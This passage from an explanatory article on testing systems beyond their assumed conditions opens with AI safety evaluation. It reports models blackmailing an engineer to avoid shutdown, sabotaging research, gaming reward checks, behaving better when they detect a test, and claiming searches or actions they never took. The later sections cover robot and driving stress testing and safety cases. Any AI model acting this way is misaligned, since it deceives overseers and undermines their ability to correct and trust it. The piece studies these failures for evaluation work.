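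Safety tests often come from the same source as the training examples. *SafeMol* (2026) describes safety training for a model that works with molecules. Some of its test items used instruction templates that also appeared in the training data. When the researchers replaced these with instructions found in neither the training nor the validation data, the rate of successful attacks stayed low. This is a useful check of whether the result depends on the instructions' wording, but the rest of each test item was unchanged.

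Training and testing can also share a grader, in which case the trained model may learn that grader's quirks. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) avoided this by using two evaluator models, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3 32B. Agents trained on data from one were always tested with the other.

Evaluators can measure how far test prompts differ from training prompts by training a classifier to tell them apart. Its score, the AUC, is the probability that it ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random training prompt, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998 for three safety benchmarks, and 0.503 for two random halves of the training data. A high AUC alone doesn't show that the scenarios differ, because the classifier may be relying on prompt length or formatting.

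The same researchers also found that categories of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts together made up 39% of the test prompts. Malware and cyberattacks, at 2.1% of the training prompts, improved the most, with harmful responses falling from 24.2% to 3.8%. That is encouraging, but the category was not held out of training.

### Training near the test and far from it

Anthropic ran an unusually direct comparison of the two approaches. Its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios, which involved blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

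| Added training data | Size in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, where the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, where the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these explained dilemmas | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations where a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |

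The last two datasets look equally good on these scores, but they differ in held-out automated audits, in which another model invents a wider range of situations and plays the user. The advice data reduced misbehavior in these audits, while training on dilemmas like the test did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on dilemmas like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

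Kutasov and colleagues describe the three scenarios as held out from the rest of training. The advice data does leave them out, but the researchers also used the scenarios to compare many versions of their datasets, so the 1% is probably somewhat optimistic. The audits are better evidence, but they also cover a finite list of failures, and the researchers say they cannot rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests miss.

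Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, also got good results on tests unlike the training. They first trained models on documents explaining a specification, a written account of how the model should behave and why. They then fine-tuned the models on short conversations consistent with it. In the test, the model worked as a company's email agent, learned that it might be replaced, and could do harm to prevent this.

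| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Specification documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is based on the first stage of deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about its specification before it answers. With much more data, this approach also came close to zero on Qwen3-32B, so the documents may matter less when there are many conversations.

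The email test differed from the conversations in length, tools and how the temptation arose, but its subject was not entirely new. The specification gave guidance on self-preservation and the fear of termination, which the test is about. The result is good evidence that principles carry over from chat to agents. A test on an unrelated temptation, such as hiding a costly mistake, would be better evidence of whether they carry over to new subjects.

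*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested guard models, which watch conversations for misconduct, on datasets left out of their training. Adding more varied training data consistently helped them catch scheming (secretly working against the developers' aims), but on some other datasets it made no difference or worsened their performance. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models' best and worst categories within each group of safety tests. In the tests of resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, the gap was 47 points. The researchers liken this to overfitting on familiar risks, but it could also mean that some categories are harder.

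### Problems that ordinary tests miss

A new scenario can also miss a problem by being too far from the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to general questions. When a question mentioned being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

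They found the same pattern with insecure code. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when it had to format its answers like code. Further training on 10,000 examples of good conduct reduced the problem but did not remove it.

An evaluator therefore needs some tests that resemble the suspect parts of the training data and some that don't. Writing them requires knowing which parts are suspect, and this is another reason to ask for the provenance records described earlier.

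### Evaluation awareness

A scenario can lie outside the training data and still be easy to recognize as a test. A model that can recognize when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would in real use. It may also behave worse if it concludes that its actions have no consequences.

OpenAI measured the problem on a well-known set of scheming tests, which come from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, Apollo Research and elsewhere. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, ran GPT-5.2 on these tests and on tests for reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They compared the results with real ChatGPT conversations:

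| Measure | Real conversations | Scheming and reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy of GPT-5.2 classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions being evaluated | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| The model reasons about how it is being overseen | 0.12% | 61.9–76.0% |

If training lowers the rate of misconduct on tests like these, the rate alone doesn't show whether the model has become more honest or better at noticing tests. Training can change how often a model mentions testing. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report in which the rate of such mentions rose from 20% to 80% while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in training.

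Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, but that it also mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being evaluated. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model behaving better when it thinks it is being tested.

Counting such mentions gives only a lower limit on how often a model recognizes a test, because it can do so without saying so. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about its own results, in which Beam mentioned testing about as often in most safety tests as in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. The classifier could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all six, with an AUC above 0.7.

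Asking a model directly whether a transcript is a test gives something closer to an upper limit on how well it recognizes tests. On EvalDetectBench's 746 transcripts, 12 models distinguished tests from real use with AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each company's family, the newest model did best. The scores depend partly on where the real transcripts come from. All the models tended to rate conversations generated by Claude as more like real use, and which model generated a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. Evaluators should therefore use real transcripts from the same family as the model under test, where these exist.

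### Realistic settings and unusual tasks

The UK AI Security Institute separates two causes of evaluation awareness. The environment may look fake, for example because a tool returns implausible results, or the task may be one that rarely comes up in real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested these causes separately in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They built a close imitation of the coding tool Claude Code and used it to run both ordinary tasks from real use and scenarios with an opportunity to sabotage safety research.

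On the ordinary tasks, the models could barely tell the imitation from real sessions. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models still recognized the sabotage scenarios as imitations, often because the stakes were unusually high. A more realistic imitation can't fully solve this, because testing how a model handles a rare, high-stakes task requires giving it such a task.

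In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make automated audits more convincing. Before each step, the auditing model drafted several versions, and a copy of the model under test criticized them and chose the most realistic. The researchers then gave the model under test pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which it judged the audit more realistic, which would be 50% if it could not tell the two apart.

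| Model tested | Ordinary audit | Refined audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The refined audits also brought out different misconduct. Sonnet 4.6, which had refused blunter versions of harmful requests, complied more often when the requests seemed part of routine work. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less because the realistic audits gave it little reason to take the drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, that the original audits had provoked. Changing an audit's realism can therefore raise or lower the same model's score.

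Making the audits more realistic also moved them further from the behavior they were meant to test, especially for GPT-5.5. Longer audits that used a similar amount of computation found more misconduct, but their transcripts were less realistic. I would use long audits to search for failures and realistic ones to judge how much to trust a result that shows no failures.

### Replaying real conversations

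Instead of inventing scenarios, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the share after release. The replayed conversations also looked much less like tests, and all three rates of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

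For kinds of misconduct whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories that allowed a comparison with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, replay was right 92% of the time, and the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, replay's forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

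The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real product, which better engineering could reduce.

Replay reflects how people used earlier models, so it provides little evidence about abilities those models lacked. It also tends to miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

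Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's logs, but they can replay public conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. That is accurate enough to show roughly which failures are common.

### Choosing among the remedies

Whether to use new scenarios depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure how a model performs in ordinary use or in unfamiliar situations. For ordinary use, requiring novelty can be a mistake. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) gives the example of a transit agency's chatbot. Many users will ask what a monthly pass costs, so the question belongs in the test even if the model saw it in training. Talwar proved that an evaluator who sees only a model's answers to possibly leaked test items can measure its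 performance accurately only if a fairly small number of inputs make up most of the model's use. Otherwise, the evaluator needs fresh inputs.

Having independent authors write scenarios is the best remedy for blind spots in the developer's own. Souly and colleagues, who work for a government institute, found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. But one of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also played the users and tools in their scenarios. Independent authors should also use a model from another family for these roles, or at least check whether changing the model alters the results.

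Scenarios in new domains and languages take little effort to add but are easy to get wrong. A translated scenario keeps its plot, so a model may still recognize the situation. It is better to have fluent speakers write new scenarios around local institutions and customs. For a new domain, developers should keep the whole subject out of training, including any written principles that discuss it.

Long agent tasks reveal misconduct that can't occur in a short chat. In the longer, more realistic audits, Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not taken and skipped required approvals. These tasks are hard to simulate because the model's actions change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. A detector picked the simulation as the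 real session 11.6% of the time, and 49.5% of the time when the imitating model had aids including the original session, the matching code and records of past tool calls.

**Fixing tests before training** prevents developers from adjusting the scenarios to suit the model. Developers must also not use the scores for tuning, as with held-out families of image corruptions. Williams and colleagues also registered their hypotheses in advance, which is why the failed comparison for GPT-5.4 is on record. Fixed tests are least reliable for assessing deliberate misuse, because defenses that did well on fixed collections of attacks have often done worse against attackers who adapt.

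Developers who can use only two of these methods should probably combine replay with a small private set of scenarios written by outside authors. Replay covers common situations in realistic form, and the private set can include the rare, high-stakes choices that past conversations almost never contain.

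## Searching for failures outside the set and estimating what was missed

In all the out-of-set tests described so far, someone chose the condition to test, such as a longer pole, a rubber glove or an unfamiliar email scenario. The conditions outside an assumed set are unlimited, so evaluators need a method for choosing among them and an estimate of what they haven't tried.

### A procedure for choosing probes

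A probe is a test that an evaluator chooses to look for a failure outside the assumed set. The table lists seven kinds, with examples for a warehouse robot whose designers assumed loads of up to 20 kg and floor friction from 0.5 to 1.5.

| Probe | Example | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise severity until failure | Add weight until the robot tips over | The margin beyond the assumed range | Factors nobody thought to vary |
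| Combine factors | A heavy load on a sloping floor | Failures that need two causes | Failures that need more causes than the test combines |
| Vary what the simulator holds fixed | Delay the motor commands | Reliance on a constant | Effects the simulator can't represent |
| Swap the simulator | Repeat the tests in another physics engine | Reliance on one program's errors | Errors that both programs share |
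| Work back from a harmful outcome | Ask how the robot could hit a worker | Causes of the worst harms | Harms nobody listed |
| Use incident records | Recreate a reported collision | Failures that have really happened | New or unreported failures |
| Use testers who have not seen the design | Let warehouse staff write tests | The designers' blind spots | Blind spots that the testers share |

A sensible order is:

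1. Ask the outside testers for ideas before they see the list of assumed conditions, because the list may narrow their thinking. Someone who has the list can then mark which ideas lie outside the set.
2. Collect incident records, including near misses and records from similar systems. A report may say only that the floor was wet, so testers should try several degrees of wetness.
3. Work back from the most harmful outcomes.
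4. Add the constants in the simulator's configuration files to the factors found so far.
5. Raise the severity of each factor separately, then combine the most damaging ones.
6. Repeat some of the passed and failed tests in a second simulator.

### Severity sweeps and combinations

A severity sweep starts at the edge of the assumed range and makes the condition harsher in steps until performance falls below the required level. The evaluator then tests between the last pass and the first failure to locate the limit more precisely. This works only if performance falls steadily. A robot might shake badly at one speed and run smoothly at a higher one, so the sweep should continue for a few steps after the first failure.

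*AdjointFlow*, on a method that reconstructs objects from the waves they scatter, includes a sweep over measurement noise. The table gives the relative error of the reconstruction for four kinds of object:

| Added noise | Triangles | Overlapping squares | Simplified head | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| 20% | 1.7% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 38.6% |
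| 40% | 3.5% | 17.8% | 15.8% | 65.2% |

If an evaluator accepts errors of up to 10%, the method tolerates 40% noise on triangles but less than 10% on brain scans. A sweep that used only triangles would greatly overstate the method's robustness. The steps between noise levels are also too coarse for brain scans, so the next tests on them should use perhaps 1%, 2% and 5% noise.

Varying one factor at a time can miss failures that need several causes, as the LIBERO tests of paired changes showed. Ten factors at three levels each have 59,049 combinations, but about 15 well-chosen combinations can include every pair of levels from different factors at least once. Those tests can still miss a failure that needs three particular levels together.

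### Swapping the simulator or solver

The solver swap in *AdjointFlow*, mentioned earlier, is a small example of this probe. The reconstruction errors were:

| Solver for the test data | Triangles | Overlapping squares | Simplified head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8th order, as in training | 1.108% | 1.143% | 0.379% |
| 6th order | 1.122% | 1.150% | 0.382% |
| 4th order | 1.112% | 1.242% | 0.726% |

The error on the simplified head nearly doubled with the 4th-order solver, but stayed well below the best competing method's 1.323% error on the original data. The other errors hardly changed, probably because the method starts from a rough image computed from the measurements, and these images were almost identical between solvers even though the measurements differed by up to 10%.

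The swap supports a narrow claim about solver precision. All three solvers use finite differences, which approximate a wave by its values on a grid, so they may share errors. The solver test also left out brain scans, which were by far the most sensitive to noise. A stronger test would use a solver that another team built with a different numerical method.

When two simulators give different results, the disagreement shows which conditions to measure on real equipment, but not which simulator is right. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes a similar approach for the system under test, which is to run two different autopilots in one vehicle and record their disagreements as signs of challenging scenarios. This can find difficult cases that nobody listed, but it misses those where both autopilots make the same mistake.

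### Working back from a harmful outcome

Reverse stress testing starts with a failure and asks what could cause it. The term comes from banking, where a bank imagines its own collapse and looks for events that could bring it about. For the warehouse robot, the steps might be:

1. Choose an outcome, such as the robot running over a worker's foot.
2. List what must be true just before it happens. The foot is in the robot's path, and the robot doesn't stop in time.
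3. Ask what could prevent the stop. The sensor might miss the foot, the stop command might arrive late, or the wheels might slide.
4. Continue until each cause is something a tester can create, such as dark shoes on a dark floor, a busy wireless network, or spilled oil under a full load.
5. Compare these conditions with the assumed set, and test those it leaves out.

The designers' set covers friction and load, so it may already include some slippery floors. It doesn't include shoes or wireless delays, so a severity sweep over friction and load would not test either.

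*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) uses dangerous intermediate states that experts identify to guide an automatic search for failures. The search still depends on the experts knowing which states are dangerous.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for the most likely path to a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied it to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system to find the most likely ways two aircraft could nearly collide. The search does not require knowing how the system works internally.

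For a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing, it works as follows:

1. The evaluator defines failure, such as the car touching the pedestrian, and sets a time limit for each run.
2. The evaluator lists the disturbances that the search may use, such as changes in the pedestrian's speed and errors in the car's sensors, and assigns a probability to each.
3. At each moment, the search program chooses a disturbance.
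4. The simulator applies it, and the car's software responds.
5. The simulator returns the probability of the disturbance and reports whether a failure has occurred.
6. The search program receives a smaller penalty for a likely disturbance than for an unlikely one. If time runs out without a failure, it receives a large penalty, which can depend on how close the car came to the pedestrian.
7. The program repeats the run many times and uses reinforcement learning to reduce its total penalty.

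*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the problem as

maximize P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ being in E

where each s is a state of the simulation, each a is a disturbance, and E is the set of failures. If the penalty for a disturbance is the negative logarithm of its probability, the smallest total penalty belongs to the most likely path. Three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each give a path probability of 0.001, so the search would choose them over a single disturbance with a probability of 0.0001, if both led to a failure and everything else were equal.

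P is a probability in the simulator, and the evaluator chooses both the simulator and the disturbances, so adaptive stress testing has its own assumed set. If the disturbances include only pedestrian movements and sensor errors, the search will never find a brake failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which extended the method from aircraft to cars, calls for more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians.

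Even when the list is complete, the search can go wrong if the probabilities are wrong. Suppose a crash requires five sensor errors in a row, and the evaluator assumes that the errors are independent, each with a probability of 0.1. The probability of all five is then 0.00001. But if the errors come from dirt on the lens, each might be followed by another 90% of the time. The probability would then be 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.066, which is more than 6,000 times higher. A search that assumes independence would rank this path far too low.

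Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, identify two other practical problems. The search tends to find crashes no driver could avoid and to find the same types of failure repeatedly. They built knowledge about driving into the search and found a wider range of failures.

Another limit is that the search needs many runs. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, found failures in a simple simulator first and then adapted them to a detailed one. This took significantly fewer steps in the detailed simulator than searching there from the start. The method works best when the two simulators fail in similar ways, because a search in the simple simulator can't find failures that exist only in the detailed one.

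Evaluators can use adaptive stress testing outside the designers' assumed set by adding disturbances that the designers left out to the search. If the search covers only the designers' ranges, it is a thorough in-set test. Lee also describes a version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which is useful for checking whether an update has introduced new weaknesses.

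### Dividing 1,000 trials

Suppose an evaluator can run 1,000 trials and believes that the outside probability δ is about 2%. The bound on failure in deployment would be about 2.3% if the robot passed 1,000 in-set tests, and about 3.0% if it passed only 300. The other 700 trials are therefore more useful outside the set if they help the developers widen it enough to bring δ below about 1.3%. They may also reveal a serious failure that in-set tests could never find.

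One reasonable division is:

| Use | Trials | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident records and outside testers' ideas | 150 | 15 scenarios, 10 trials each |
| Causes found by working back from harm | 100 | 10 causes, 10 trials each |
| Severity sweeps | 200 | 10 factors, 20 trials each |
| Combined factors | 100 | 20 combinations, 5 trials each |
| A second simulator or real hardware | 100 | Repeats of 50 passed and 50 failed tests |
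| Private probes on the final version | 50 | A check that the repairs work on unfamiliar conditions |
| In-set tests on the final version | 300 | A 95% limit of 1% on in-set failures if all pass |

Ten trials are enough to look for frequent failures. They have a 95% chance of exposing a failure that occurs in 26% of trials, but would probably miss one that occurs in 2%. The in-set tests come last because repairs can change the system, and the limit applies only to the version tested. If the developers widen the set, those 300 tests must also sample the added conditions at the frequencies expected in deployment.

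The division of trials should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. Showing that the failure rate inside the set is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 in-set tests with no failures, so 1,000 trials aren't enough however the evaluator divides them. If simulation takes little time and compute, the evaluator can run the in-set tests in simulation and keep most of the hardware trials for probes outside the set.

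Evaluators can also move trials from one probe to another as results arrive. For driving simulations, *WM-Cov* (2026) recommends stopping tests of a scenario family when coverage is growing little, recent runs reveal few new failure types, and the uncertainty interval around the failure rate is narrow. It also requires few errors caused by the simulator itself and no gaps in the required conditions. A long run without new failures may only mean that this simulator can't reveal any more, so the next trials should go to a different kind of probe.

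### The Good–Turing estimate

Probes can reveal missing conditions, but because evaluators choose them deliberately, they can't show how often such conditions occur. A log from real use can. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 using an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the chance that the next event will be of a kind not yet in the log:

chance of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of logged events and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. To see why this works, suppose we remove one event from the log. Its kind is missing from the remaining events only if it appeared exactly once, so the fraction of events that would have been new is f₁/n.

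If a warehouse log has 2,000 events and 30 kinds of event appear exactly once, the estimated probability that the next event will be of a new kind is 30/2,000, or 1.5%. *STADS* (2018), which applies this idea to software testing, points out that the inverse of this probability gives the expected number of tests before the next discovery. For the warehouse, that is about 67 events.

The estimate has a standard error of about √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If f₂ is 12, the standard error is 0.37 percentage points and a rough 95% upper limit is 2.1%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error is at most about 0.618/n for the worst possible distribution. For 2,000 events, that is a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. The worst case is a log dominated by rare kinds, so a log with only 30 of them should give a more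 accurate estimate.

The figure can inform δ only if the following conditions hold:

- The log covers all the conditions the system met, including those it handled well. A log of failures gives the chance of a new kind of failure instead.
- The events are independent samples of future use. A thousand readings from one rainy afternoon count for little more than one event.
- One consistent rule decides which events are of the same kind.
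- Every condition within a logged kind lies inside the assumed set U. If U includes damp floors but not flooded ones, "wet floor" is too broad to be a single kind.

Designers who fixed U before collecting the log don't need the Good–Turing estimate. They can estimate δ by counting the events that fell outside U, so 40 out of 2,000 would give about 2%. But designers often build U from the log and include every kind of event they find. No logged event can then fall outside U, so they need the Good–Turing estimate, which puts δ at 1.5%. If they left some logged kinds out of U, they should add those kinds' share of the logged events to this estimate.

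### How the estimate fails

**Coarse categories** make the estimate too low. If the warehouse sorts its 2,000 events into only "dry floor" and "wet floor", neither kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows how much the categories matter in data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting by activity alone gave 14 kinds, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With much finer categories, about 95% of the data belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples.

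Very fine categories cause the opposite problem, since every event is unique in some detail. Li and colleagues, whose method bounds the chance of an unseen failure, constructed a case in which 5% of sessions fail and every failure counts as new. The chance of a new failure then stays at 5% however long testing continues. They suggest that developers who repair failures as they find them count a failure as new if the existing repairs would not prevent it. For δ, a similar rule would count a condition as new if the design doesn't already allow for it. Evaluators should calculate the estimate with two or three sets of categories and report the range.

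Changing environments make old logs misleading. Li and colleagues show how to correct for a known change by weighting each event by its probability in deployment divided by its probability in testing. If night shifts made up 10% of the log but will make up 40% of future use, each night event gets a weight of 4 and each day event a weight of 2/3. The correction requires knowing both percentages. If conditions can change arbitrarily from one event to the next, past events give no information about the next one, so no statistical method can help.

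Logs from existing sites can understate how often new kinds of events will occur at another site. In an invented example, a company has logs of 400 events from each of five warehouses, and 60 events at the fifth are of kinds absent from the other four. The chance of meeting a kind not seen at the other four was therefore 15% at that warehouse, even if the combined log of 2,000 events gives an estimate of 1.5% for the chance that the next event is of a new kind. Repeating this comparison with each warehouse left out in turn gives a better idea of what to expect at a sixth.

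Adversaries choose conditions because the system can't handle them. An attacker who discovers an unlogged weakness may use it in every attempt, so a 1.5% chance under ordinary use doesn't measure the risk under attack.

Even an accurate estimate of how often failures occur doesn't show how harmful they are. A new kind of event that occurs once in 10,000 hours could be a harmless dropped box or a fatal collision. Li and colleagues note that sampling can't put an upper bound on expected harm if an event too rare to detect can cause unlimited damage. Working back from harmful outcomes is a better way to look for such events.

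The estimate can also show that much more testing is needed. Li and colleagues tried their method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. The chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure began at about 15%, and the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that this chance had fallen below 10%. With a cheaper but imperfect automatic judge, it needed fewer trusted labels (896) but more sessions (8,943).

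### Use in automated driving

Makers of automated vehicles face this problem under ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken. They must evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods in the standard for evaluating the remaining risk.

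One of the standard's stopping rules requires driving a distance of −ln(α)/A without hazardous behavior, where A is the acceptable rate of such behavior and α is the accepted chance of wrongly passing an unsafe vehicle. With A at one event per million kilometers and α at 5%, the distance is about 3 million kilometers. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) stresses that the drive must also cover the relevant known and unknown hazards well enough, for example through the choice of routes. Three million kilometers on one quiet highway would satisfy the formula but provide little evidence about safety on city streets.

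*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) uses a method related to the Good–Turing estimate to check whether driving data contain every type of scenario, such as a lane change or emergency braking. The method treats finding every type like filling a sticker album. The researchers assume that one type is still missing, choose a probability for it, and calculate how many recorded scenarios would give a 95% chance of seeing every type. If the data contain more scenarios than that and no new type has appeared, collection can stop.

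| Assumed probability of the missing type | Highway, 15 known types | City, 30 known types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,991 | 46,007 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,966 | 47,876 |

The highway numbers are close to three divided by the assumed probability, as the rule of three predicts. The first city number is much larger because some known city types are as rare as 1 in 10,000, and the calculation requires every type to appear.

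These two sets of scenario frequencies are fictional. A third set in the same experiments came from real American driving data, but the analysts had assigned every recording to one of six types they had defined by hand. Hauer and colleagues point out that this prevented the discovery of new types. They also warn against relying on data from a small part of the driving task, such as a single straight 10 km stretch of highway, and note that traffic rules and habits differ between countries.

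Even with a complete list of scenario types, a test suite can be poor if it omits common scenarios or is dominated by rare ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares the mix of scenarios in a test suite with the mix expected where the vehicle will operate. Because limited data leave the real mix uncertain, it reports the difference as a range rather than a single number.

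## Stating and defending the assumed set in a safety case

A regulator or buyer deciding whether to allow a system into use needs more than test results and an estimate of δ. Developers use this evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Rail, aerospace and nuclear engineers have long written safety cases, and some AI developers now do so too. The argument should include the assumed set so that reviewers can challenge it, but developers often leave it in the background material.

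### Where the assumed set hides

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the common division of a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the robot waits for cars before crossing". Evidence is a record that establishes facts, such as a test log. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A defeater is a reason to doubt any of the three, for example that the log leaves out crossings at night.

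Most safety cases also have entries for context and assumptions, which record where the system will operate and what the writers take for granted. In Goal Structuring Notation, a popular way of diagramming safety cases, an assumption is by definition a statement deliberately left unsupported. If the writers enter "the test scenarios represent the operating environment" as an assumption, all the test results serve as evidence for the performance claim, and none of them bear on whether the assumption is true.

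An unsupported assumption can weaken the whole case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a seven-part fragment of a case about AI-assisted cyberattacks. Being 95% confident in the overall claim required 99.3% confidence in each part, because all seven had to hold and 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If one part is an assumption about deployment conditions that warrants only 90% confidence, the total falls to 86%. Leaving that assumption out of the calculation would give 96%.

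### A faulty fragment and its repair

Suppose a company wants approval for a robot that delivers groceries along sidewalks and across streets. A failure here means that the robot enters the road when it should have waited. The company submits this:

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot crosses streets safely on its delivery routes. |
| Context | Normal conditions in the city center. |
| Assumption | The simulated scenarios represent the delivery routes. |
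| Argument | A robot that passes all representative scenarios is safe on the routes. |
| Evidence | 3,000 simulated crossings without a failure. |

The designers trained the robot in daylight, on dry or damp pavement, with drivers who obey traffic signals. The 3,000 test scenarios came from the same program, so none of them could test what the robot does when a driver runs a red light. "Normal conditions" is also vague enough that the company could call almost any accident abnormal afterwards.

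The repair turns the assumption into a claim that evidence could refute:

| Entry | Repaired text |
|---|---|
| Stated set | Daylight, dry or damp pavement, vehicles that obey signals and drive at up to 50 km/h. |
| Operating limits | No trips in snow or after dark. |
| Claim about the set | Within these limits, at most 0.6% of crossings fall outside the stated set. |
| Evidence for δ | A log of 4,000 supervised crossings on the real routes. |
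| In-set evidence | 3,000 tests at the frequencies found in the log, without a failure. |
| Out-of-set evidence | 120 trials on the real robot in conditions outside the set. It failed in 30 without the response below and in 6 with it. |
| Response to leaving the set | The robot waits on the sidewalk and calls a remote operator. If it is already in the road, the operator takes over. |

In this invented log, 60 of the 4,000 crossings were outside the set, which gives a 95% upper limit on δ of 1.9%. But 44 of the 60 took place in snow or after dark, and the operating limits now exclude those conditions. That leaves 16 in 3,956, with an upper limit of 0.6%. The designers fixed the set before the log began, so they can count these crossings directly and don't need the Good–Turing estimate.

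The in-set tests give an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate inside the set, so by the earlier formula the failure rate in deployment is at most about 0.7%. This bound assumes the robot fails in every crossing outside the set. If the 120 trials are a fair sample of those crossings, the robot fails in at most about 10% of them, and the bound drops to 0.16%. Testers chose the trial conditions, so the sample may not be fair, and the safety case should report both figures.

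At 1,000 crossings a day, one bound allows up to seven failures a day and the other allows between one and two. Neither rate is low enough for a robot without a supervisor. The faulty fragment seemed to support full approval, but the repaired one supports only further supervised trips. The company can also see from the repaired fragment that it should next work on the 16 crossings its design doesn't allow for.

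The company also has to be able to enforce the operating limits. It can look up the time of sunset before each trip, but snow may start when the robot is halfway there, so the safety case needs a rule for that.

### How driving standards handle the problem

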